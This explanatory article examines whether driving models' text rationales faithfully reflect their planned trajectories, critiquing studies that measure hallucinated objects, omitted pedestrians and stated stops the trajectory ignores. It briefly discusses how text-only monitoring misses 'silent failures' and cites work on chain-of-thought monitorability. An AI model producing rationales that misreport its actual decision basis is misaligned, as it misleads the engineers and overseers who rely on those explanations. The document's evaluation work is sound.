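# Verifying the faithfulness of natural-language explanations from autonomous driving models

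## What does it mean for a driving model's explanation to be faithful?

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and the state of a car, and outputs a trajectory and a short text. The trajectory is the sequence of positions the model plans for the car over the next few seconds. The text gives a reason for the manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the red light". Papers call this text a chain of thought or a chain of causation; a plainer word is rationale.

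A driving model's rationale is faithful when it reflects what determined the trajectory. Developers present the rationale as a view into the decision. When NVIDIA (2026) launched its Alpamayo family of driving models in January, the press release described the rationales as "showing the logic behind each decision". A rationale such as "slowing for the red light" can fail to do this in three ways. The light may be green. The light may be red, but the planned trajectory runs straight through it. Or the light may be red and the car may slow, but only because of the van in front, so it would have done the same with no light there. Checking only the colour of the light and the speed of the car will not reveal this last failure.

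### What the model takes in and puts out

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write such a model as $a = H(F(x))$. The input $x$ consists of images, sometimes laser range measurements, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. $F$ is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and it turns $x$ into an internal representation. The action head $H$ turns that representation into an action $a$. Some heads output the action as text tokens, some compute the numbers directly, some score a list of candidate trajectories and pick one, and others generate a trajectory by repeatedly refining random noise.

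NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model with a head of the noise-refining kind. The model works through one long sequence,

$$[\text{images},\ \text{motion history},\ \text{rationale},\ \text{trajectory}],$$

in which each part depends on all the parts before it. The history covers two seconds. The trajectory has 64 waypoints at ten per second, each with a position and a heading. The network does not predict these positions directly, because raw positions carry sensor noise that upset the training. It predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and a simple equation of motion converts them into a path.

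The language model writes the rationale first. Then a separate network, the trajectory decoder, refines noise into a trajectory in ten small steps. It has access to the language model's internal state from processing the images, the motion history and the rationale. The decoder can therefore get information about the traffic light from either the rationale or the images, and nothing in the architecture forces it to use the rationale.

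NVIDIA has since built a product line on this design. NVIDIA (2026) released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 in March, and its *LLM Info* page dates the weights of the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to August. The newest model for cars is Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced on 10 November. It has two billion parameters so that it can run inside the vehicle, and it saves computation in routine driving by generating a rationale only when one is needed. Some of its trajectories therefore have no rationale to verify. On 3 December, NVIDIA (2026) added the family's latest release, Alpamayo 2 Edge for robotics, which is designed for humanoids, industrial vehicles and other machines.

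### Text after, beside or before the trajectory

The oldest approach is to generate the explanation after the model has made its driving decision. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) began this line of work in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They trained one network to predict acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, and a second to describe and justify the car's behaviour, such as by saying that it slows down because it is about to merge onto a busy highway. The second network received the first one's outputs as an input. Kim and colleagues saw the risk that its text would only justify behaviour after the fact, and they distinguished such rationalizations from introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. To get introspective explanations, they tied the two networks' visual attention together so that the text would draw on the image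 regions that had influenced the controls. Researchers then began using language models for the planning itself. Hu and colleagues describe GPT-Driver as an early case, with DriveGPT4 attaching natural-language rationales to decisions and DriveLM structuring the reasoning as questions and answers about the scene. Later models such as Alpamayo-R1 generate the reasoning before the trajectory.

In 2018, Kim and colleagues needed example explanations to train on, so they asked annotators to watch 6,984 videos, imagine being a driving instructor, and write down what the driver did and why. They conceded that the results were often an observer's rationalizations, and that nobody can collect a human account of what the controller was "thinking". The training set in *Alpamayo-R1* is far larger, at 700,000 video segments, and more carefully labeled. Annotators, or GPT-5 in the automatic part of the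 pipeline, watch the six seconds after the key moment and choose the driver's decision from a closed list. They may cite as causes only things visible in the two seconds before that moment, which keeps future events out of the reasons. The result is still an outsider's account of a human driver. A model that imitates such texts learns which reasons people give for braking, but it may not brake for those reasons itself.

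A second arrangement produces the text and trajectory in parallel. A shared network feeds two heads, one that writes the text and one that plans the trajectory, and neither takes the other's output as input. Editing the text therefore cannot change the trajectory, which is also true when the text is generated after the trajectory. The two outputs may still agree closely because they come from the same internal representation.

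In the third arrangement, the trajectory decoder takes the text as input, either directly or in compressed form. Alpamayo-R1's decoder takes the full rationale. In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the text affects the trajectory only through a single planning token $s$. The language model first answers questions about the scene and the right action, then produces $s$, which depends on the scene, the stored history, the user's instruction and the answer just given. A generative planner then turns $s$ alone into a trajectory.

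Fu and colleagues compared ORION's design with others in a simulator, keeping the sensors and the language model the same. The driving score credits the distance completed and deducts points for infractions. Writing the trajectory out as plain text did worst, at 42.23. A dual-system design, in which the language model passes a short command such as "turn left" to a conventional planner, did only slightly better. ORION reached 77.74. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor result of plain text to the weak arithmetic of language models, which seems right. Still, the output a person could read most easily produced the worst driving. A version of ORION trained without most of the question-answering still scored 74.10, so much of its driving skill evidently does not come from learning to describe what it is doing.

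### Faithful, plausible and useful

The standard terms come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either one without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and so relies on reasoning the model never used. Conversely, if a driving model brakes for long shadows and outputs "slow down for the shadow", the explanation is faithful, and an engineer needs this information even though a passenger would find it absurd.

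Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who need an explanation do not already know how the model reached its decision. Many evaluations ignore this point. Reference answers written by people have the same problem, because they record what the model should have considered. By this standard, the best-known figure for rationale quality in *Alpamayo-R1*, a 45% improvement from reinforcement learning, measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A large reasoning model graded each explanation by how well it matched the decision and causes in a reference text, so a driving model could get full marks even if its decoder ignored the explanation.

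They also warn against trusting a design merely because it looks transparent. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, even if the model writes its reasons first. A rationale can influence the trajectory only if it comes before it, but coming first doesn't show that it did. A rationale written afterwards might still report the influences correctly.

Strict faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation of a dozen words compresses a computation over billions of parameters, so someone can always find an input for which it misdescribes that computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and regions of input. For a driving model, that would mean measuring how often its explanations match the real causes of its actions at signalled junctions, for example, or in fog.

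A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whatever its relation to the real decision process. There is good evidence that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is functional. On difficult scenes, the best of six sampled trajectories was on average 0.868 m from the recorded drive when the model had trained with rationales, against 0.994 m when it had trained on trajectories alone. But training on text may have improved how well the shared network models traffic, in which case the gain would appear regardless of how the decoder uses the rationale.

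### Three relations that can be tested

Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so researchers test three related properties. The first is grounding, meaning that the scene supports the claims in the rationale. Testing it requires evidence about the road, such as camera images, laser range measurements or a map. The second is text-trajectory agreement, meaning that the planned trajectory carries out the manoeuvre the text states. A checker needs only the text and the trajectory to test this. The third is causal dependence, which holds if changing the meaning of the rationale changes the trajectory. Testing it requires altering the text inside the model and running the decoder again.

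The rows below show that the three can vary independently. In each row, the rationale is "stop for the stop sign", and the intervention replaces it with "carry on, the road is clear".

| What happens | Text true of the scene? | Trajectory does what the text says? | Trajectory depends on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is real. The car drives on at full speed, with either text. | Yes | No | No |
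| There is no sign, only a red poster. The car stops, but drives on after the replacement. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sign is real. The car stops, with either text. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sign is real. The car slows to a crawl without stopping, and after the replacement it does not slow at all. | Yes | No | Yes |

People tend to misclassify the poster case. The rationale is false, but it may well be faithful, because the car stopped in response to a sign that the model wrongly detected. A rationale that is false but faithful is good evidence of what went wrong.

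The car that stops with either text passes both of the tests that an outside observer can run, but the intervention shows that the text did not cause the stop. The rationale may still have given the right reason, because the sign in the image may have caused both the text and the stop. To find out, an engineer would have to change the scene instead of the text, by erasing the sign from the image and seeing whether the car still stops. Foutter and colleagues used image-editing software to build test scenes on this principle. In their illustration, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the model changes lanes because of it. If the tree is removed, a faithful model should drive straight on.

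Their formal treatment locates the difficulty precisely. Write $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the rationale and $a$ for the trajectory. A model that reasons before acting has the form

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o).$$

The $o$ in the first factor lets the trajectory depend directly on the images and bypass the rationale. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires the trajectory to depend only on the final step of the reasoning, so overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. Testing this at scale is impractical, so they check consistency instead: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the decision and the justification. They state that a model can pass all these checks while computing the trajectory by a process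 other than the stated reasoning.

They also hold that a strictly faithful model must pass all the checks, but this is less convincing. The proof assumes that each stage the model generates will be consistent in meaning with the previous one. The poster is a counterexample, at least on the ordinary understanding of consistency. A model could see a poster, output "stop sign", and stop purely because of those words, yet the text would still fail the comparison with the scene. It is safer to treat truth about the road and faithfulness to the decision as separate properties and to test each separately.

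### A car, a green light and a pedestrian

A hypothetical example illustrates most of these distinctions. A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a city street, and its model outputs "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light". There is a lead vehicle, but the traffic light is green. The rationale also omits a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb.

The claim about the lead vehicle is grounded. "Red light" is a misstatement, a wrong claim about a real object. If there had been no traffic light, it would have been an invented object, which many papers call a hallucination. The missing pedestrian is an omission, because a person entering the road matters to the decision to slow down. Some gaps in a rationale are not omissions. Under the labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators should prefer the immediate cause, so a car behind a stopped vehicle is labelled as waiting for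 that vehicle, even if the light further ahead is red. A model trained on such labels will leave out some red lights by design. All three kinds of error occur in current models, at rates that vary considerably with the model and the counting method.

Suppose the planned trajectory brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², so that the car is down to 6 m/s after six seconds. The text and trajectory agree, but the car may be slowing for different reasons. It may be slowing for the lead vehicle, in which case the rationale is half right about the cause. The model may have misread the light, in which case the rationale's claim about the light is false but faithful. Or the decoder may have responded to the pedestrian, whom the text omits but whose image the decoder can use, in which case the rationale misses the real cause entirely. The text and trajectory are identical in all three cases, so an engineer can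 distinguish them only by changing "red" to "green" in the text, or removing the pedestrian or the lead vehicle from the images, and running the model again.

### Measures and kinds of test

Research on checking rationales often reports precision, recall and F1. Precision (P) is the share of a check's alarms that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real errors that raise an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. Suppose 20 rationales in a batch of 100 contain an error, and a check raises 25 alarms, of which 15 are right and 10 are false alarms on sound rationales. Its precision is 60%, its recall 75% and its F1 about 67%.

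For trajectories the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two paths:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - p_t^{\star} \rVert .$$

Here $p_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, and $p_t^{\star}$ is usually where a human driver went. If the driver in the recording held a steady 15 m/s past the green light, the gently braking plan would end 27 m behind after six seconds, with an ADE of about 9 m. A common variant, minADE, samples several trajectories and counts only the one closest to the recording. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because a car on the road has to commit to one trajectory without knowing which is best. Neither formula includes the rationale, so a model can have a low error with any text as its rationale.

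Both of these errors come from open-loop testing, in which the model plans against recorded data and its plan never moves the car. In closed-loop testing, the plan does move the car, usually in a simulator, and the next images show the consequences. The two methods can rank models differently. Fu and colleagues report that an earlier model, DriveTransformer-Large, has a lower open-loop error than ORION (0.62 m against 0.68 m) but a worse closed-loop driving score (63.46 against 77.74). Errors that are small in open-loop testing can accumulate when the plan moves the car.

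Closed-loop tests have limits too. In the 75 simulated scenarios that *Alpamayo-R1* uses, other cars and pedestrians replay their recorded movements, so a pedestrian at the kerb would step out at the same moment whether or not the car had begun to slow.

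## How often do current models misdescribe the road?

Published error rates for driving rationales range from zero to 72%, depending on the model, the scene and what the researchers counted as an error. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) compares Alpamayo-R1's rationales with object labels from recorded drives. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes that each contain one hazard. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a manual review of 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's rationales.

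None of the three covers the newest Alpamayo models. NVIDIA's model card for *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists about 3.7 million training rationales, roughly five times as many as Alpamayo-R1 had, so the newer model may well make fewer errors. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests Alpamayo 1.5, but it scores the model's answers to questions about a scene, such as which objects influence the driving. A model could answer those questions well and still write poor rationales when it drives.

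### Matching words against object labels

Mayumu and colleagues took 100 clips of real driving and ran Alpamayo-R1 on each one three times, changing only the random seed. They searched the resulting 300 rationales for keywords from ten categories of object and ten of action. For 282 of the runs they had automatic labels of the objects around the car within half a second of the prediction. From these they computed what they call entity fidelity:

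$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|E(r) \cap E^{*}|}{|E(r) \cup E^{*}_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

Here $E(r)$ is the set of objects that the rationale $r$ names, $E^{*}$ is the set of objects in the scene, and $E^{*}_{\text{relevant}}$ is the subset of $E^{*}$ close enough to matter. The score is the number of named objects that are in the scene, divided by the number of objects that are named, relevant or both. Inventions and omissions both make the denominator larger. Mayumu and colleagues wanted one score for both errors because an invented obstacle can cause a needless stop and a missed one can cause a collision.

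In the earlier example, the car's rationale is "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light", but the light is green and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The rationale names two of the three relevant objects and omits the pedestrian, so it scores 2/3. It would get the same score if it had the light's colour right, because the formula compares objects and ignores their state.

That calculation assumes complete labels, but the study's labels cover only automobiles, people, trailers and trams, not traffic lights. If the checker therefore counts the light as invented, only the lead vehicle matches and the score drops to 1/3. Mayumu and colleagues do not state whether they scored lights this way or left them out. Either way, their study cannot detect a misread light.

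Mean entity fidelity was 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Mayumu and colleagues counted 25 invented objects in 282 runs, a rate of 8.9%. Claims about a lead vehicle were confirmed 98.1% of the time, and claims about crossing traffic 75.4%. Their lead figure is an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, the average of entity fidelity and a separate score of 49.6% for whether the trajectory carries out the stated action. They describe it as the text matching the scene less than half the time. That is wrong because the action score doesn't measure whether the text matches the scene, and entity fidelity is a mean overlap between two sets, not the share of rationales that are true.

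A rationale can get a low score without containing any error, because the labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* favour short texts that name only the factors behind the decision. If the car is following another one, with a third car parked alongside and someone walking on the pavement, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" is a good rationale. But if the lead car, the parked car and the pedestrian all count as relevant, it scores 1/3, about two percentage points below the study's average of 35.3%. The published figures don't show how much of that average comes from short but correct rationales like this one.

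### Which pedestrians did the model miss?

The most alarming result in the study is a count of 94 missed pedestrians. A pedestrian was considered relevant if they were within 30 m of the car lengthwise and 15 m sideways. This zone covers 1,800 square metres, half of it behind the car, so it can include people on the far pavement and people the car has already passed. It is also rather short for a moving car. At 15 m/s the car covers 30 m in two seconds, so a driver should already be slowing down for a person stepping into the road 40 m ahead, but that person falls outside the zone. Any check for omissions needs to define relevance by more than distance.

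The denominator is also doubtful. Mayumu and colleagues write in their abstract that the 94 missed pedestrians were in a third of "pedestrian-relevant scenes", and their results give the share as 33.3%. But 94 is exactly a third of 282, the number of all runs with object labels. The abstract is right only if every one of those runs had a pedestrian in the zone. It seems more likely that the denominator includes scenes with no pedestrian. In that case, the rate among scenes with a pedestrian is higher than 33.3%, perhaps much higher, though the wide zone inflates the count. The runs are also not independent, since each clip appears up to three times and the same pedestrian could account for three of the 94.

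The zone for lead vehicles has the opposite problem. It extends 4 m to either side and has no limit ahead. Traffic lanes are often about 3.5 m wide, so a car in the next lane can count as support for a claim about a lead vehicle. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 gave "keep distance to the lead vehicle" as its rationale when the vehicle was in the adjacent lane. Keyword matching with a zone this wide would probably have passed that claim, so the 98.1% for lead vehicles is likely too high.

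### Stated stops that the trajectory does not make

Mayumu and colleagues also compared the rationales with the planned trajectories. When the rationale stated lane keeping or a small sideways move, the trajectory always matched. Stated stops matched in 62.1% of cases and stated decelerations in 69.0%. In 50 of 78 mismatches, the rationale stated a stop or slowdown but the trajectory carried on.

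They blame the decoder, which they say handles sideways movement well but has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This is hard to reconcile with the model's design, because Alpamayo-R1's decoder outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second, so speed is one of the two things it controls most directly.

Some of these mismatches may occur because the trajectory covers only 6.4 seconds and must end below 0.5 m/s to count as a stop. The gently braking car from the earlier example is still doing 5.4 m/s when the trajectory ends. If its rationale were "stop", the test would record a mismatch, even if the car was braking for a light further down the road. The short trajectory won't explain every case, and it is a serious failure when the rationale is "stop" but the car holds its speed. The published figures do not separate these failures from cases where the car is still braking.

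In the same comparison, Mayumu and colleagues report low consistency between text and trajectory in 53.3% of runs, or about 160 of the 300. But they list only 78 mismatches, so at least 80 of those runs scored low without a listed mismatch, perhaps because the keyword search found no action in them. The 53.3% is therefore not the share of rationales that the trajectory contradicts.

### Different seeds and blurred cameras

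The 300 runs produced 158 distinct rationales, and in 88 of the 100 clips, the three runs did not all produce the same text. A single rationale is therefore often only one of several the model could have given for the same clip. Some of this variation is probably harmless, since "yield to the pedestrian" and "slow down for the pedestrian" mean the same thing, but the study does not report how often the meaning changed.

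This randomness causes trouble for the last of the experiments, in which Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image, covered a tenth of it with a rectangle and ran the model again. They sorted 265 valid runs by what changed:

| Text | Trajectory | Their name for it | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 (83.4%) |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 (14.3%) |
| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 (1.9%) |
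| Same | Same | Robust | 1 (0.4%) |

Mayumu and colleagues regard the silent failures as the most dangerous, because anyone who monitors only the text would miss them. The idea is sound, but the experiment lacks a control. The decoder generates each trajectory from random noise, so two runs on identical images will usually produce slightly different trajectories. The paper does not say how far a trajectory must shift to count as changed, or how often the text and trajectory change when the images are unaltered.

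Their seed experiment gives a rough estimate of how often the text changes by chance. All three runs produced the same text in 12 clips. In each of the other 88, at most one of the three pairs of runs can have matched. So two undisturbed runs on the same clip produce the same text between 12% and 41% of the time. After the blurring, the text stayed the same in 39 of 265 runs, or 14.7%, which is inside that range. Unless they held the seed fixed, which they do not mention, chance alone might account for nearly all the changes in the text.

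The labels are also questionable. If the car plans to follow the same vehicle 20 cm further to the left, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" is still the right reason, so there has been no silent failure. And a run counts as faithful whenever both outputs change, even if the new text is unrelated to the new trajectory.

### A definition that a decorative text can meet

Mayumu and colleagues also offer a mathematical condition for faithfulness. Let $R$ be the rationale, $T$ the trajectory and $X$ the model's input. A perfectly faithful model, they write, satisfies

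$$I(R;T \mid X) \approx 0 .$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the trajectory when the input is already known. The paper argues that if this value is zero, the scene accounts for everything the rationale and the trajectory have in common, so the rationale is grounded in the scene and is not a rationalization of the trajectory.

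The condition above can identify the wrong model as faithful. Suppose two models face the same scene many times, and both write "stop" in half of the runs and "carry on" in the other half. In the first model, the decoder follows the text, so anyone who reads the rationale knows what the car will do. The mutual information between rationale and trajectory is one bit, the maximum possible here. In the second model, the decoder always brakes, regardless of the text, so the mutual information is zero and the condition counts this model as the faithful one.

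That is backwards. The first model would be the one that fits Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition, under which the scene can influence the trajectory only through the text. A model that printed "drive carefully" in every scene would also meet Mayumu and colleagues' condition.

Even if a good model should not waver between "stop" and "carry on" in the same scene, the condition still cannot separate faithful models from unfaithful ones when the input fully determines the text, because the mutual information is then zero whatever the decoder does with the text. Work on language models treats this quantity the opposite way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reasoning text can help a monitor only if the value is above zero, and note that an explanation written to fit the output can also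 make it positive.

Mayumu and colleagues do not estimate how often Alpamayo-R1 misdescribes the road, but they report a link between fidelity and driving error. Runs with a fidelity of at least 0.5 had a mean ADE of 1.694 m. The mean for the rest was 34.5% higher, at 2.278 m. A low fidelity score could serve as a warning if this link held up, but busy scenes would produce the link on their own. They contain more relevant objects, which lowers the fidelity of a short rationale, and they are harder to drive through, which raises the ADE.

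### One hazard at a time in a simulator

Researchers who use recorded traffic have to argue about which objects mattered. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber mostly avoided this by building their own scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene has clear weather, no other traffic and one critical feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. If that feature is a pedestrian in the car's lane, nothing else in the scene would be a better explanation, so a rationale should mention the pedestrian.

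Three large language models labeled every rationale by majority vote, with access to the true type and position of the hazard. This method is much better at interpreting the text than a keyword search. A person independently labeled 200 of the rationales, and agreement was close to perfect, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.949 on each of the four properties.

The table gives the percentage of rationales that mention the hazard when it is more than 20 m, 10 to 20 m, and less than 10 m away. A dash means too few observations.

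| Hazard | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 39 / 25 / 100 | 71 / 75 / 83 | 76 / 76 / 86 |
| Car stopped in the car's lane | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / – | 100 / 100 / – |
| Car stopped in the next lane | 100 / 100 / 91 | 99 / 57 / 85 | 99 / 72 / 82 |
| Red light | 37 / 100 / 86 | 28 / 51 / 75 | 24 / 51 / 89 |
| Stop sign | 17 / 84 / 61 | 62 / 100 / 96 | 57 / 99 / 79 |

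All three models reliably mention a car that blocks the road, but ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 often omit pedestrians. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 m ahead, ORION left them out three times out of four, and Alpamayo 1.5 about one time in four. Even within 10 m, Alpamayo 1.5 omitted the pedestrian in 14% of its rationales. These are the clearest omission rates in the three studies, since it is hard to see what else the rationale should have been about.

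The low figures for distant lights are less serious than they look, because for most of the stretch beyond 20 m the car doesn't need to respond to a red light yet. The cars start 80 m away and never exceed 8.5 m/s, and gentle braking from that speed takes about 24 m.

Mentioning the car in the next lane is not desirable, because that car is not in the way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the Alpamayo models filter it out as it moves to the edge of the view and stops being relevant. The drop in mentions at 10 to 20 m fits this suggestion, but the rise within 10 m does not, because the car is then closest to the edge.

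### Red lights that the text calls green

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often rationales that mentioned a traffic light got its colour right. Within 10 m of a red light, ORION was correct only 54% of the time, compared with 72% for Alpamayo-R1 and 87% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo-R1 was least accurate on green lights, with only 41% correct at 10 to 20 m, which is worse than guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 was at least 80% accurate for both colours at every distance.

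Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all rationales that correctly report the red light:

| Distance to the red light | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 m | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 10 to 20 m | 81% | 50% | 43% |
| Less than 10 m | 46% | 54% | 77% |

ORION is the best of the three at 15 m and the worst at 5 m, so a single accuracy figure for any of these models would depend mostly on how much of the driving happened at each distance. When Alpamayo 1.5 fails at 10 to 20 m, it has usually just not mentioned the light. Within 10 m, ORION more often makes the more serious error of claiming that a red light is green.

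### Objects that are not there

ORION's rationales contain made-up details far more often than those of the Alpamayo models. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's rationales contained something made up, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Nguyen and colleagues had already excluded one recurring error from ORION's count, a phantom car exactly 30 m ahead. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, ORION's rate was 32% to 55% and the Alpamayo rates stayed below 5%. When a car blocked the lane, the Alpamayo rates fell to zero, probably because a single large obstacle is hard to misidentify.

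One group of Alpamayo errors should be excluded before these rates are compared with the 8.9% from Mayumu and colleagues. With a stopped car in the next lane, 35% to 40% of Alpamayo-R1's rationales within 20 m counted as hallucinated, as did 12% to 22% of Alpamayo 1.5's. Most of these misstated what a real car was doing rather than inventing an object, such as "a white sedan is overtaking in the left lane" when the sedan was standing still. A checker that tests only whether a car is present would accept that rationale.

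ORION also contradicts itself more often than Alpamayo. Nguyen and colleagues read 126 of ORION's outputs and found contradictions between its answers in 14.3% of them, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. But ORION answers three questions at each step, while an Alpamayo rationale is a single sentence and has few opportunities for contradiction.

CARLA is familiar ground for ORION, which trained on images from it. The Alpamayo models trained on real cameras, and licence terms kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing them on that kind of material. Their error rates here are therefore probably too high. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its rationales named speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It seems unlikely that it does this on ordinary suburban streets. ORION has no such excuse for its inventions. On the other hand, an empty road in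 clear weather is an easy test, and real traffic offers many more things to get wrong. (Nguyen and colleagues also tested causal dependence, by replacing the text.)

### What human annotators rejected

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by running Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator, on scenes that software had reconstructed from real drives. They collected 150 rationale-trajectory pairs into a dataset called DriveAlignBench. Annotators read each rationale alongside the camera images and the video up to that moment, without looking at the trajectory.

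A rationale counted as reliable if every claim it used to justify the manoeuvre was accurate and visible in the images, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons supported it. Of the 150 rationales, 100 met all three criteria. In 43 (29%), Alpamayo 1.5 made a claim about the scene that was inaccurate or not visible in the images, even though the images were close to those it trained on. Seven rationales proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, and six gave reasons that didn't support the manoeuvre. These counts overlap because six rationales failed two criteria.

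Rejecting "unsupported" claims is a stricter standard than rejecting false ones. For example, the annotators rejected a claim that a vehicle ahead was slower if the images did not make the relative speed clear, even though some of those vehicles may have been slower. This standard seems right for a text that is supposed to justify a manoeuvre, but it produces more failures than comparing the claims with the true state of the road would.

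The failures cluster in certain manoeuvres:

| Stated manoeuvre | Reliable rationales |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Following a lead vehicle | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Adjusting speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Acceleration to overtake has the lowest rate, but ten examples are weak evidence. Among the manoeuvres with a decent number of cases, lane changes are the worst, and they account for 26 of the 50 unreliable rationales. This makes sense because a single image usually shows whether there is a lead vehicle, while justifying a lane change depends on which lane leads where and whether there is a gap, perhaps behind the car.

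The headline rate depends heavily on the mix of scenes. Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover as many road types and manoeuvres as possible, and 28% of the sample is lane changes, though cars spend far less of their time changing lanes. Without the lane changes, the unreliable share falls from 33% to 22%. The 22% is still not a rate for ordinary driving, because the remaining scenes were also chosen for variety. Yu and colleagues say that their headline rate describes only this benchmark.

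One person assigned most of the labels. Two annotators worked through 20 pairs together, then one labeled the rest and the other checked ten, agreeing on nine. Ten pairs are too few to show much about how another annotator would have judged the borderline cases.

### Why nobody should average these rates

The table illustrates the problem by applying all three methods to the original rationale from the running example and to two alternatives. The results depend on two assumptions: the entity-fidelity check treats the unlabeled traffic light as invented, and the pedestrian is the hazard that the text should mention.

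| Rationale | Entity fidelity, after Mayumu and colleagues | Hazard mentioned, after Nguyen and colleagues | Verdict, after Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light" | 1/3 | No | Unreliable |
| "Slow down for the lead vehicle" | 1/2 | No | Reliable |
| "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 1/2 | Yes | Reliable |

The second rationale passes the human check because everything in it is true and slowing down is safe. The annotators checked the claims a rationale makes, so an omission did not count against it. Entity fidelity does account for omissions but gives the second and third rationales the same score, even though a passenger would much prefer the car to have noticed the pedestrian. Only the mention rate distinguishes the two, but "slow down for the pedestrian and the red light" would also pass.

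Averaging the three results would therefore combine an overlap between sets, a frequency at a given distance and the share of texts that passed an inspection. It would also combine three different models, two of which were tested in a simulator new to them. Weighting the average would not help, because the studies count different errors.

Measured error rates differ even for the same model and the same kind of error. In the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a pedestrian in its lane 86% of the time when it was within 10 m of them. Foutter and colleagues edited fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into images of 66 real driving scenes, and a language model judged that Alpamayo 1.5's text responded appropriately to 16.9% of those hazards. Alpamayo 1.5 had never trained on AI-generated images, which may explain some of the gap, although it hadn't trained on CARLA's pedestrians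 either.

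## How can independent perception check the objects and conditions a rationale names?

The studies of error rates relied on positions fixed by a simulator, labels computed after the drive, or people with time to study the video. A moving car has none of these, so a check on the road has to get its evidence from other perception systems. The candidates are an object detector, a tracker that follows each object from frame to frame, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), radar, a map and a traffic-light classifier. The check splits the rationale into single claims, compares each claim with a source that can test it, and labels it supported, contradicted or not checkable.

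In the running example, a car travels at 15 m/s and its model outputs "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light", although the light is green. If the instruments work well, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a vehicle ahead | Object class | Detector and lidar: a car at 25 m | Supported |
| It is in the same lane | Position | Lidar and map: 0.3 m from the lane's centre line | Supported |
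| It is slower (implied) | Motion | Tracker: 12 m/s | Supported |
| There is a traffic light ahead | Object class | Camera detector and map: one light | Supported |
| The light is red | State | Traffic-light classifier: green | Contradicted |
| The vehicle and the light are why the car slows | Role as a cause | None | Not checkable |

A check of object classes alone would ask only whether there is a vehicle and whether there is a traffic light. Both are there, so the false rationale would pass. (The pedestrian stepping off the kerb is not in the table at all, because a list of the rationale's claims cannot include what the rationale omits.)

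Early measures of object hallucination in image descriptions were designed to check only whether objects are present. CHAIR (2018) counts objects that a caption names but the image's labels don't include. POPE (2023) asks a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a car in the image. Later work on general images, such as *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), also tests for wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects.

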